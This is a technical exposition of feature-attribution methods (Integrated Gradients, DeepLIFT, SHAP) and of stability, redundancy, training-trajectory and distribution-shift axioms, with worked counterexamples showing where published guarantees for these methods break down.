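# Stability, redundancy, training and distribution-shift axioms for feature attribution: which methods satisfy them and where they fail

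## What a feature attribution is and what it is measured against

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input a score. For example, a credit model takes an applicant's age, income and number of open accounts (the features) and returns a predicted risk of default. An attribution for that prediction is a vector with one score per feature, and each score measures how much the feature contributed. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had in mind developers looking for faults in a network and doctors who want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

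Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP and Grad-CAM are among the best-known attribution methods. Permutation importance is older, and researchers sometimes also use general statistical measures such as mutual information and HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion) for attribution. Different methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even a single method may give unsteady scores when very little has changed. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with four axioms, which cover small changes in the input, duplicated features, model updates and mild shifts in the data.

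A feature's attribution score depends on what the input is compared with, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Suppose f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + x2 and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 4. If we compare the input with (0, 0), the obvious attribution is (3, 1), because x1 contributed 3 and x2 contributed 1. If we compare it with (1, 0) instead, the attribution is (0, 1), because x1 has not changed.

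### Why "absent" needs a baseline or a background distribution

Sundararajan and his co-authors argue that attribution needs a comparison because people blame a cause by imagining the outcome without it. For a network, they represent the absence of the cause with a baseline, a single reference input such as a black image or a vector of zeros, preferably one for which the output is close to zero.

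In practice, a feature also can't simply be left out, because most models need all their features to compute anything, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*. The expression f(1, ?) has no value until something supplies the missing input. Covert and colleagues found 26 existing methods that work by removing features, and these methods supply the missing values in quite different ways.

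Suppose the two features are always equal in the data, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each half the time. What does the example model return when x1 = 1 is present and x2 is absent?

- With zero as the baseline, it returns f(1, 0) = 3.
- With x2 drawn from the data independently of x1, it returns the average of f(1, 0) = 3 and f(1, 1) = 4, which is 3.5.
- With x2 drawn given that x1 = 1, x2 has to be 1, and the answer is 4.
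- With a new model trained on x1 alone, the answer is again 4, because 4x1 fits these data perfectly.

The second and third conventions replace the single baseline with a background distribution, a set of reference inputs over which the method averages. Independent draws feed the model the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data and on which a complicated model may behave in any way. Conditional draws avoid such inputs but require an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to get with many features. Covert and colleagues prefer the conditional version because it alone is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defined it with conditional draws and then offered independence as a simplifying assumption to make it computable, so the name has referred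 to two different quantities from the beginning.

For a linear model with independent draws, the SHAP score of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the example the averages are 0.5, so the scores are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. They add up to 2, which is the output of 4 minus the average output of 2. A baseline of zero gave scores of 3 and 1. The ratio between the scores is the same for both references here, but only because both features are equally far from their averages.

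### One prediction or a whole dataset, the model or the data

The scores so far are local, meaning that each explains one prediction. A global score describes a feature's role across a whole dataset. Permutation importance, for example, measures how much worse the model's predictions become when one feature's values are shuffled among the rows. The two kinds of score can differ sharply without either being wrong. If x1 equals 1 in every row, shuffling it changes nothing and its permutation importance is 0, while its local score against a zero baseline is still 3. Part of that gap comes from the choice of reference. Local SHAP scores with the same dataset as background would also be 0 for x1, since its value always equals its average.

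Researchers turn local scores into global ones and global measures into local ones. Averaging the magnitudes of many local scores gives a global ranking. Sengupta and colleagues made two global measures, mutual information and HSIC, local by adding Gaussian noise around each input and measuring dependence across the noisy samples. The result depends on the width of the noise, a choice that the original global measures do not involve.

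Attribution scores also differ in whether they describe the model or the data. If we add to the example a third feature x3 that is an exact copy of x1 in the data but that the model never uses, a score that describes the model should be zero for x3. A score that describes the data should be the same for x3 as for x1, because x3 predicts the output just as well. Mutual information gives the two features the same score, even when the output is the model's own prediction.

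In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) name these aims after the two halves of the title and show the difference on health-survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP, the form with independent draws, gave body mass index no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses.

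They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they give a test case for each option. With a loan model, applicants who reset their features to the average in the order of their interventional scores cut their predicted risk much faster than those who followed the conditional scores. With gene data, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, the conditional scores recovered more of those 40 genes. The loan result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is defined as exactly the change in output from resetting that feature to its average. The loan test therefore illustrates the distinction well but is weak evidence that one method is better.

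The seven methods fall out as follows.

| Method | Scope | What it describes | What stands for "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | one prediction | the model | a baseline |
| DeepLIFT | one prediction | the model | a baseline |
| SHAP | one prediction | the model (interventional), or model and data together (conditional) | a background distribution |
| Permutation importance | a dataset | the model's error on labelled data | the feature's own values, shuffled |
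| Mutual information | a dataset | dependence in the data | nothing |
| HSIC | a dataset | dependence in the data | nothing |
| Grad-CAM | one prediction | the model, at an inner layer | nothing |

### The classical axioms

Nobody has true scores to check an attribution method against, so much of the field argues from axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have. Five axioms recur, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) defines most of them formally.

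- Completeness: the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline (or minus the average output over the background).
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the model's output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.
- Dummy: a feature that the model does not use scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.
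- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however differently their layers are arranged.

Not every popular method passes. DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed.

Three of these axioms determine the scores for the example model. By linearity, the scores for 3x1 + x2 are three times the scores for the model x1, plus the scores for the model x2. The model x1 does not use the second feature, so by dummy that feature gets zero, and by completeness the first feature gets the whole difference, 1 − 0 = 1. The scores are therefore (1, 0) for the model x1 and, by the same steps, (0, 1) for the model x2. Any method that satisfies the three axioms and uses the baseline (0, 0) must return 3 × (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 1).

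Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value behind SHAP both satisfy all five axioms, but they can give different scores when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along that line x1 is always the smaller number and alone determines the output, so the scores are (1, 0). The Shapley value switches the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's gains. Either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0, so the full gain of 1 is credited to whichever is switched on second, and the scores are (1/2, 1/2). The 2017 paper claimed that Integrated Gradients is unique under a further restriction on the form of the method, but others later found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn needed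 different sets of axioms to prove uniqueness.

The five axioms concern one fixed model at one fixed input, so they place almost no limit on how scores at neighbouring inputs relate, which matters for reliability. For example, an artificial rule that uses the Shapley value when x1 is below 1 and Integrated Gradients otherwise satisfies all five axioms at every input, because at each input it coincides with a method that does. But for min(x1, x2) with x2 = 3, its scores jump from almost (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) as x1 reaches 1.

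Symmetry and implementation invariance also don't determine how to divide credit between duplicated features. If x1 and x2 are identical in every row of the data, the models 3x1 + x2, 4x1 and 4x2 make the same predictions on that data. With a zero baseline, their scores at (1, 1) are (3, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Symmetry allows these unequal scores because swapping x1 and x2 changes each function at inputs outside the data. Implementation invariance allows the scores to differ between models because it applies only to networks that agree on every possible input, not to those that agree almost everywhere.

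### Lipschitz continuity, correlation and Wasserstein-1 distance

To prove anything about small changes one needs a way to measure them. For the scores, the usual tool is Lipschitz continuity. Write φ(x) for the attribution at input x. Then φ is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for any two inputs u and v,

‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The scores can change at most L times as much as the input does. For 3x1 + x2 with a zero baseline, φ(x) = (3x1, x2) and L = 3: moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) moves the scores from (3, 1) to (3.3, 1).

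Lipschitz continuity is stronger than continuity, which only rules out jumps. The square root of x is continuous at 0, but increasing x from 0 to 0.0001 raises the square root by 0.01, a hundred times the change in x, and this ratio grows without limit closer to 0. Sarpong and Commey require one constant L for all pairs of inputs. The stability axiom of Sengupta and colleagues only requires a constant that holds near the given input, and it can differ between inputs. Under either definition, a method can meet the requirement and still be useless in practice, for example if L = 10,000. L also depends on units, since it changes by a factor of 100 when someone records a length in centimetres instead of metres.

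Correlation measures how closely two features follow a straight-line relation. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit have correlation 1. To study near-duplicates, Sengupta and colleagues build a copy x2 = αx1 + √(1 − α²)Z, where Z is independent noise. If x1 and Z both have variance 1, then x2 has variance 1 and its correlation with x1 is α. The typical gap between the copy and the original is √(2(1 − α)), which is still about 0.14 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.99. Correlation can miss relations that are not straight lines. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, x and x² have correlation 0 even though x fully determines x². Mutual information and HSIC can detect such relations, which is one reason to use them.

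Measuring a shift in the data requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving every point of a dataset by 0.1 in the same direction gives W1 = 0.1, as does moving one point in a hundred by 10 and leaving the rest in place.

If the scoring rule φ stays fixed and is Lipschitz with constant L, its average scores on the old and new data differ by at most L × W1. The optimal transport plan pairs each old point X with a new point Y, and the average scores differ by at most the average of ‖φ(X) − φ(Y)‖ over these pairs. That is at most L times the average of ‖X − Y‖, and the average of ‖X − Y‖ equals W1.

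Other distances do not give this guarantee. Total variation, for example, measures how much mass moves but not how far. If 1% of the data moves from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1,000, the total variation distance is only 0.01, but the average score of x1 in the example model rises by 30. W1 for the same shift is 10, so with L = 3 the bound is exactly 30.

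## Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way. For a model f, a baseline b and an input x, the score of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(b + t(x − b)) dt.

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes when only feature i changes. The integral averages this rate along the line from the baseline (t = 0) to the input (t = 1), and the factor in front is how much the feature changes along that line. For 3x1 + x2, the two rates are 3 and 1 everywhere, so with a zero baseline the scores at (1, 1) are 3 and 1. For the product x1x2, the rate for x1 is the value of x2, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 1/2. By symmetry, both scores are 1/2.

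For a product of powers, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a share proportional to its exponent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare this with the Shapley value on a product in which x1 has exponent 100 and x2 has exponent 1. Integrated Gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each feature half.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Along the line, the output changes at the rate Σ (x_i − b_i) ∂f/∂x_i, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(b). Software approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended evaluating the gradient (the vector of partial derivatives) 20 to 300 times.

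### Which axioms single it out

The integrated gradients formula goes back to a value that Aumann and Shapley defined in 1974 for games with infinitely many players, each of negligible weight. Economists later used that value to divide a joint cost among users, and the first argument that the formula is unique for networks drew on their work. A path method integrates the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, which need not be straight. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together, citing a 2004 theorem by Friedman on cost sharing.

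*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem doesn't carry over from cost sharing to networks. In cost sharing, the joint cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, so its scores can be negative, which allows methods that Friedman's setting rules out. The paper's counterexample attributes x1x2 at the input (1, 0), with a zero baseline, along a path from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The output rises by 1 while x1 changes and falls by 1 while x2 returns to 0, so the scores are (1, −1). This method satisfies all four axioms, but no average over monotone paths, on which features never reverse direction, can produce the −1, because x1x2 never falls when a feature rises.

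They repaired the claim with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no score may be negative. For models with continuous gradients, completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom leave only averages over monotone paths. The Shapley value is such an average, over all the paths that switch features on one at a time, so something more has to separate it from Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found four sets of conditions that do:

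- The method uses a single monotone path, satisfies symmetry, and gives the same scores after a change of units (affine scale invariance).
- The method satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality means that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, scores are proportional to the features' values.
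- The method satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. Under symmetric monotonicity, if feature i never raises the output of one model faster than feature j raises the output of another, then i's score per unit travelled is no higher than j's.
- The method divides products of powers by their exponents, and its scores for polynomial approximations converge to its scores for the model.

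The third and fourth sets of axioms apply to smooth models and need additions for networks with kinks. None of the four sets requires similar scores at neighbouring inputs. The fourth requires similar scores for neighbouring models, but only for polynomial approximations, whose outputs and derivatives both approach the model's. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies each set, so accepting any of them means accepting the instabilities below.

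### Small changes in the input

The stability axiom (A1) requires the scores to be Lipschitz near the given input. Sengupta and colleagues derive a bound for Integrated Gradients in two steps. Write G(x) for the gradient averaged along the line, so that the scores are x − b times G(x), feature by feature. If the input changes by δ, the scores change by

δ · G(x + δ) + (x − b) · (G(x + δ) − G(x)).

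If M is the greatest length of the gradient along the lines, the first term is at most M‖δ‖. For the second term, suppose that the gradient is itself Lipschitz with constant L. The point a fraction t of the way along the line moves by only tδ, so the gradient there changes by at most Lt‖δ‖, and t averages 1/2. Together,

‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (M + (L/2)‖x − b‖) ‖δ‖.

For x1x2 with a zero baseline, moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) changes the scores from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.55), a drift of 0.07. With L = 1 and M about 1.49, the bound is 0.22, roughly three times the drift. The bound also grows with the distance to the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects both the scores and the guarantee.

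In their proposition, Sengupta and colleagues assume this smoothness only near the input, but their proof uses it at every point of the line. The difference matters for networks built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, because these networks have kinks where the gradient jumps. A simple example is max(x1, x2), which equals ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. With a zero baseline and the input (1, 1 + ε), where ε > 0, x2 is larger than x1 along the whole line after the baseline, so the scores are (0, 1 + ε). At (1 + ε, 1) they are (1 + ε, 0). The two inputs are √2 · ε apart and have equal outputs, but their scores are √2 · (1 + ε) apart. With ε = 0.001, the scores change 1,001 times as much as the input, and this ratio grows without bound as ε approaches 0.

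Capping the model at 1/2, so that it returns min(max(x1, x2), 1/2), makes the output constant near (1, 1) and so satisfies the proposition's assumption. But on the line from the baseline to an input near (1, 1), the output still rises to the cap on one side of the kink at x1 = x2. The scores therefore jump from (0, 1/2) to (1/2, 0) when the input crosses from one side to the other. The proposition is false as stated, but would be true if the smoothness assumption held along the whole line.

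Lundstrom and colleagues correctly put the condition on the gradient. They prove that if the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L over the whole box of possible inputs, the score of feature i is Lipschitz with constant at most M + (w/2)L, where M is now the largest absolute value of ∂f/∂x_i in the box and w is the box's width in that feature. For networks with ReLU or max units, they prove only that the scores may fail to be Lipschitz.

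The scores jump only when the line from the baseline to the input runs along a kink in the network. The kinks of a ReLU network lie on finitely many flat surfaces, so one of these surfaces must contain both the input and the baseline. If the line instead crosses a kink at an angle, a small change in the input shifts the crossing point slightly, and the scores change slightly. A jump is easy to arrange in a network without bias terms (the constants added inside the units), because every kink passes through the zero baseline. Adding a bias removes the jump in the example, but the scores are still sensitive to small changes. For max(x1, x2 + 0.001), the scores are (0, 1) at (1.001, 1) and (0.501, 0.5) at (1.002, 1), so a change of 0.001 in x1 moves half the credit from x2 to x1.

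Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the scores for max(x1, x2) do not exist at (1, 1), because the gradient is undefined along the entire path from the baseline. Software usually returns scores anyway, but they can depend on how the network computes the maximum, so in practice the method is not implementation invariant at this input. Under the common convention that the derivative of ReLU at 0 is 0, a network that computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gets the scores (0, 1), while one that computes ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gets (1, 0).

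Smoothing helps with both problems. Softplus, ln(1 + exp(αz))/α, is a smooth function that approaches ReLU as α grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the scores of a softplus network converge to those of the ReLU network if the line does not run along a kink. For the softplus version of max(x1, x2), the scores at (1, 1) are (1/2, 1/2) at every α, and L = α/2. With α = 100, the bound still allows the scores to change about 36 times as fast as the input.

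Smilkov and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2017, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the input. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each feature, the average scores are about (0.53, 0.53) and the jump disappears. These averages add up to about 1.06, but the output is 1, so completeness no longer holds exactly.

How unstable the scores are on real networks depends a good deal on the measure used. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou designed attacks that search for a small perturbation that changes which pixels in an image rank as most important. In 2024, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues applied these attacks to Integrated Gradients in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* and compared ways of scoring the damage. For one flower photograph, only 14% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but 62% of the original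 top pixels had a new top pixel within two rows and columns. They also found that random noise can look as damaging as a purpose-built attack under the usual overlap measure, and they concluded that this measure overstates fragility.

They are probably right about the usual measure, but their own can be too lenient. On MNIST's small images of handwritten digits, allowing a one-pixel shift raised agreement from about 40% to over 90%. These images have 784 pixels, and the three-by-three windows around 100 scattered pixels can cover all of them, so high agreement there doesn't prove much. They also tested adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs. It made attributions more robust on smaller datasets, but the advantage disappeared on larger ones.

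Sengupta and colleagues (2026) measured drift under random noise, with mixed results. For a two-layer ReLU network on EEG (brain-activity) recordings, Integrated Gradients had an average drift of 0.997. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 images, its reliability score, which is 1/(1 + drift), was 0.992, so the drift was about 0.008. The researchers caution that drift on images isn't directly comparable with drift on other data, so the gap doesn't show that the image network is a hundred times as stable. Averages over random noise can also miss a nearby jump. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1.1), for example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 almost never makes x1 the larger feature.

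### Duplicated features

The redundancy axiom (A2) requires consistent scores when one feature copies another, but "consistent" can mean several things. Suppose x1 and x2 are identical in the data and the model is 3x1 + x2. Merging them into a single feature z gives the model 4z, and the score of z at z = 1 is 4.

| Version of the axiom | What it requires | Scores in the example | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
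| Equal shares | The copies get equal scores | 3 and 1 | No |
| Unchanged survivor | The feature that stays keeps its score when its copy goes | 3 before, 4 after | No |
| Zero for the copy | The duplicate gets no score of its own | 1 | No |
| Preserved total | The copies' scores add up to the merged feature's score | 3 + 1 = 4 | Yes |

Equal shares holds when swapping the copies never changes the model's output and the baseline gives both the same value. Sengupta and colleagues prove this by showing that the swap then maps the line onto itself and exchanges the two scores, so the scores must be equal. They present the result as conditional compliance with A2, but their formal axiom is closer to the unchanged survivor because it deletes the copy's score and compares the rest with the explanation after merging. The symmetric model 2x1 + 2x2 gives scores of (2, 2), so equal shares holds, but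 merging the copies still raises the survivor's score from 2 to 4.

Preserved total needs no symmetry in the model. Let f take the copies x1 and x2 along with any other features, and let g be the merged model, with g(z, …) = f(z, z, …). If both copies have the same value in the baseline, they stay equal along the whole line. At every point the chain rule gives

∂g/∂z = ∂f/∂x1 + ∂f/∂x2.

Multiplying by the common distance travelled and integrating shows that the score of z is the sum of the copies' scores. The other features have the same derivatives in f and g at these points, so merging leaves their scores unchanged. If the two copies were the only features, completeness alone would fix their total. When there are other features, the chain rule ensures that merging doesn't shift credit between them and the copies.

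The result can fail when the two copies have different baselines. With the baseline (0, 1), the scores for 3x1 + x2 at (1, 1) are (3, 0), which total 3. The merged feature scores 4 with a baseline of 0 and 0 with a baseline of 1, so neither matches. Baselines can easily differ by accident when the copies use different units. If one feature is a temperature in Celsius and the other is the same temperature in Fahrenheit, the proof still holds with baselines of 0 °C and 32 °F, because a straight line in one unit is also straight in the other. An all-zero baseline represents two different temperatures, so the total may change when the features are merged.

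A nonlinear relation between the copies also breaks it. Suppose x2 is the square of x1, a third feature x3 varies freely, and the model is x2x3. At (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the scores are (0, 1/2, 1/2), so x1 and x2 together get 1/2. Replacing x2 with x1² turns the model into x1²x3, and by the exponent rule x1 now gets 2/3 and x3 gets 1/3.

Nearly duplicate features can combine this problem with the kinks. If two sensors measure the same quantity with slight noise and the model takes the larger reading, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to whichever sensor reads higher. The total attribution barely changes between measurements, but the credit keeps switching from one sensor to the other.

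### Model updates

The training-trajectory axiom (A3) requires similar models to have similar attributions, which leaves open when two models count as similar. Under parameter closeness, they are similar if their weights are close. Sengupta and colleagues assume that the gradient at each point of the line changes by at most K times the change in the weights θ. Subtracting the two integrals then gives

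‖IG_θ(x) − IG_θ′(x)‖ ≤ K ‖x − b‖ ‖θ − θ′‖.

The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so K = 1. Changing the weights from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1) moves the scores at (1, 1) by 0.1, which is within the bound of 0.14.

This guarantee also fails at kinks in the model. For max(x1, θx2) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, raising θ from 0.999 to 1.001 moves the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1.001). Even for smooth models, the guarantee requires similar parameters, so it covers little beyond neighbouring training checkpoints. A network retrained from a new random start may make almost the same predictions with entirely different weights.

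Function closeness covers that case because it counts two models as close when their outputs are close on every input. Integrated Gradients fails this version even for smooth models. Take x1 + x2 and add (1/n) sin(5n(x1 − x2)), which changes the output by at most 1/n anywhere. The extra term adds 5 cos(5n(x1 − x2)) to the derivative for x1 and subtracts it from the derivative for x2. The features are equal on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the cosine is 1 there and the scores move from (1, 1) to (6, −4) for every n. If x1 and x2 are also equal in every row of the data, the two models agree exactly on the data. For large n, cutting x2 by half a unit lowers the output by about half a unit, so anyone who read the −4 as a sign that lowering x2 raises the output would be badly misled.

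Under completeness, a small change in a model's outputs can greatly change how the total attribution is divided among the features, but not the total itself. The total is the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, so if two models' outputs never differ by more than η, their totals differ by at most 2η. In the sine example, the total stays at exactly 2.

A limit on curvature also bounds the change in each feature's score. Suppose that the difference between the models never exceeds η in magnitude and its second derivative in each feature never exceeds C in magnitude. Landau's inequality for functions defined on the whole line then limits its first derivatives to √(2ηC), so the score of feature i changes by at most |x_i − b_i| √(2ηC). With C = 2 and outputs within 0.01 of each other, the score of a feature one unit from its baseline changes by at most 0.2. For the sine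 term, C is 25n, which grows as fast as η shrinks, so the bound does not shrink. Integrated Gradients therefore satisfies A3 under function closeness only within a family of models of similar smoothness, and even there the scores can change much more than the outputs.

Sengupta and colleagues measured average drifts between checkpoints of real networks of 0.68 on the EEG recordings, 0.32 on a human activity dataset and 0.93 on Norwegian electricity demand. These values again depend on the scale of the scores.

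### Shifted data

The distributional-robustness axiom (A4) concerns the average scores over a dataset. Suppose the model and the baseline stay fixed, every old and new data point lies within distance D of the baseline, and the gradient has length at most M and Lipschitz constant L throughout that region. The bound for input changes then applies to any two points, near or far, with the constant M + (L/2)D. The transport argument for Lipschitz scoring rules then gives

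‖average new scores − average old scores‖ ≤ (M + (L/2)D) · W1.

For the function 3x1 + x2, L is 0 and M is √10, or about 3.16. If x1 increases by 0.1 at every point, its average score rises by 0.3, which is within the bound of 0.316.

Sengupta and colleagues mark Integrated Gradients as satisfying this axiom, but for a different reason. They show that the average drift at one fixed input vanishes as the noise around that input shrinks, assuming the drift is bounded by a quantity with a finite average. This doesn't establish the axiom, which compares averages over two datasets. The transport argument does, but it requires smoothness over the whole region.

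Without that smoothness, the guarantee can fail completely. If every data point moves from (1, 1.001) to (1.001, 1), the average scores for max(x1, x2) change from (0, 1.001) to (1.001, 0), although W1 is only 0.0014. The averages are more stable when the data are spread out. If x1 − x2 is uniform between −1 and 1 and every x1 rises by 0.01, only 0.5% of the points cross the kink at x1 = x2, so the averages move only slightly. A model with kinks can therefore violate A1 at particular inputs and still have stable average scores.

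Long-tailed data is a problem even for smooth models, because D then has no useful limit. For the model x1² with a zero baseline, the score is x1² itself. Moving 1% of the data from 0 to 10 and moving 0.01% of it from 0 to 1,000 both give a W1 of 0.1, but the first raises the average score by 1 and the second raises it by 100.

The bound also fails when the shift changes the scoring rule. If the developers retrain the model on the new data, the conditions for A3 apply as well. If they use the data's average as the baseline, the baseline moves with the data. In the 3x1 + x2 example, raising the average of x1 by 0.1 lowers the x1 score by 0.3 for a person whose features have not changed.

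## DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares an input with a baseline, but it uses no points between them. It runs the network forward on each and then makes a single backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients needs the gradient at many points along the line between them. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed it for networks whose gradient can be zero at an input where the features clearly matter. For example, min(x1 + x2, 1) has a zero gradient at (1, 1), and setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both tests give each feature a score of 0. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives each feature 1/2.

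### The Rescale rule

Take the network ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline. The Rescale rule works in three steps.

1. Run the network on the baseline and on the input, and record how much each unit changes. The input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1.
2. Divide each ReLU's change in output by its change in input. This ratio is the unit's multiplier. It is 1/2 for the outer ReLU and 1 for both inner ones.
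3. Go backward from the output. Multiply the weights and multipliers along each route to a feature, add up the routes, and multiply by the feature's own change. The score of x1 is 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the score of x2 is 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5.

The scores sum to 1, the change in the output, so completeness holds. When a unit's input barely changes, Shrikumar and colleagues replace the ratio with the gradient to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

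*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this procedure is ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each activation function replaced by the ratio, which is the function's average slope between the two values. In a network with one layer of ReLUs, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate as the features move in a straight line, so Rescale and Integrated Gradients give identical scores. In deeper networks, Integrated Gradients averages the product of the slopes, while Rescale multiplies the average slopes. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes Rescale as a layer-wise version of Integrated Gradients.

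Sundararajan and colleagues used a pair of networks to show that this difference breaks implementation invariance. One is the network above, and the other is ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). Both return x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2) when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so their outputs are always the same. In the second network, the inner ReLU for x1 has a multiplier of 2/3, because its input rises by 3 and its output by 2. The outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, because its input and output both rise from 0 to 1.

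| Network | Rescale at (3, 1) | Integrated Gradients at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The second network's outer ReLU is off for the first half of the straight line from the baseline to (3, 1). Rescale does not account for this because it uses only the endpoints.

Subtracting the second network from the first gives a network that always returns 0, but its Rescale scores at (3, 1) are (−0.5, 0.5), so Rescale also violates the dummy axiom. Sarpong and Commey list Rescale as implementation invariant in one table and as only conditionally invariant in another. The example shows that the first entry is wrong.

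### RevealCancel and DeepSHAP

For min(x1, x2), Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller feature, as Integrated Gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading because both features matter to a minimum, and they proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Suppose a unit with activation function σ has the input z0 at the baseline, and let p and n be the sums of the positive and negative contributions to the change in that input. The positive contributions together get

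½[σ(z0 + p) − σ(z0)] + ½[σ(z0 + p + n) − σ(z0 + n)],

and the negative ones get the same expression with p and n swapped. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, p and n. Within each group, features share the credit in proportion to their contributions.

A network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3) with a zero baseline, the ReLU's input has a positive part p = 1 from x1 and a negative part n = −3 from x2, and its output of 0 splits into 1/2 for x1 and −1/2 for x2. Subtracting these from the direct contributions of x1 (1) and x2 (0) gives scores of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and 0 + 1/2 = 1/2, which are the Shapley values.

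Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on simulated DNA sequences. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether two short patterns were both present, which is similar to taking a minimum. Rescale and Integrated Gradients sometimes gave a strong match to one pattern a total score of zero or less, but RevealCancel did not. However, RevealCancel produced noise in the convolutional layers, so the cleanest version used Rescale there and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. On handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse. "DeepLIFT" therefore refers to several methods, and each rule needs to be checked against the axioms separately.

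RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks in the table, but it isn't implementation invariant either. If the network for min(x1, x2) computes x1 − x2 in a separate linear unit before the ReLU, DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers assigns that unit's whole change, here −2, to n. The ReLU then no longer receives the separate parts, so the scores go back to (1, 0).

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, aims to approximate interventional SHAP with little computation. It runs DeepLIFT against each of a set of background inputs and averages the scores, and the averages satisfy completeness. Shrikumar and colleagues did something similar with shuffled copies of each DNA sequence as references. *ISeeU* (2019), which applied DeepLIFT to predictions of death in intensive care, describes how repeated use of RevealCancel and the chain rule passes approximate Shapley values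 back to the inputs. The approximation can be poor: with zero as the only background input, DeepSHAP built on Rescale gives (1, 0) for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), while exact SHAP gives (1/2, 1/2). Averaging over more background inputs need not help, because each run has its own error.

### Small changes in the input

Sengupta and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT satisfies the stability axiom (A1) away from the boundaries where a ReLU switches on or off. Within a region that contains no such boundary, they write the scores as M(x − b), where b is the baseline and M is a constant matrix, so changing the input by δ changes the scores by Mδ.

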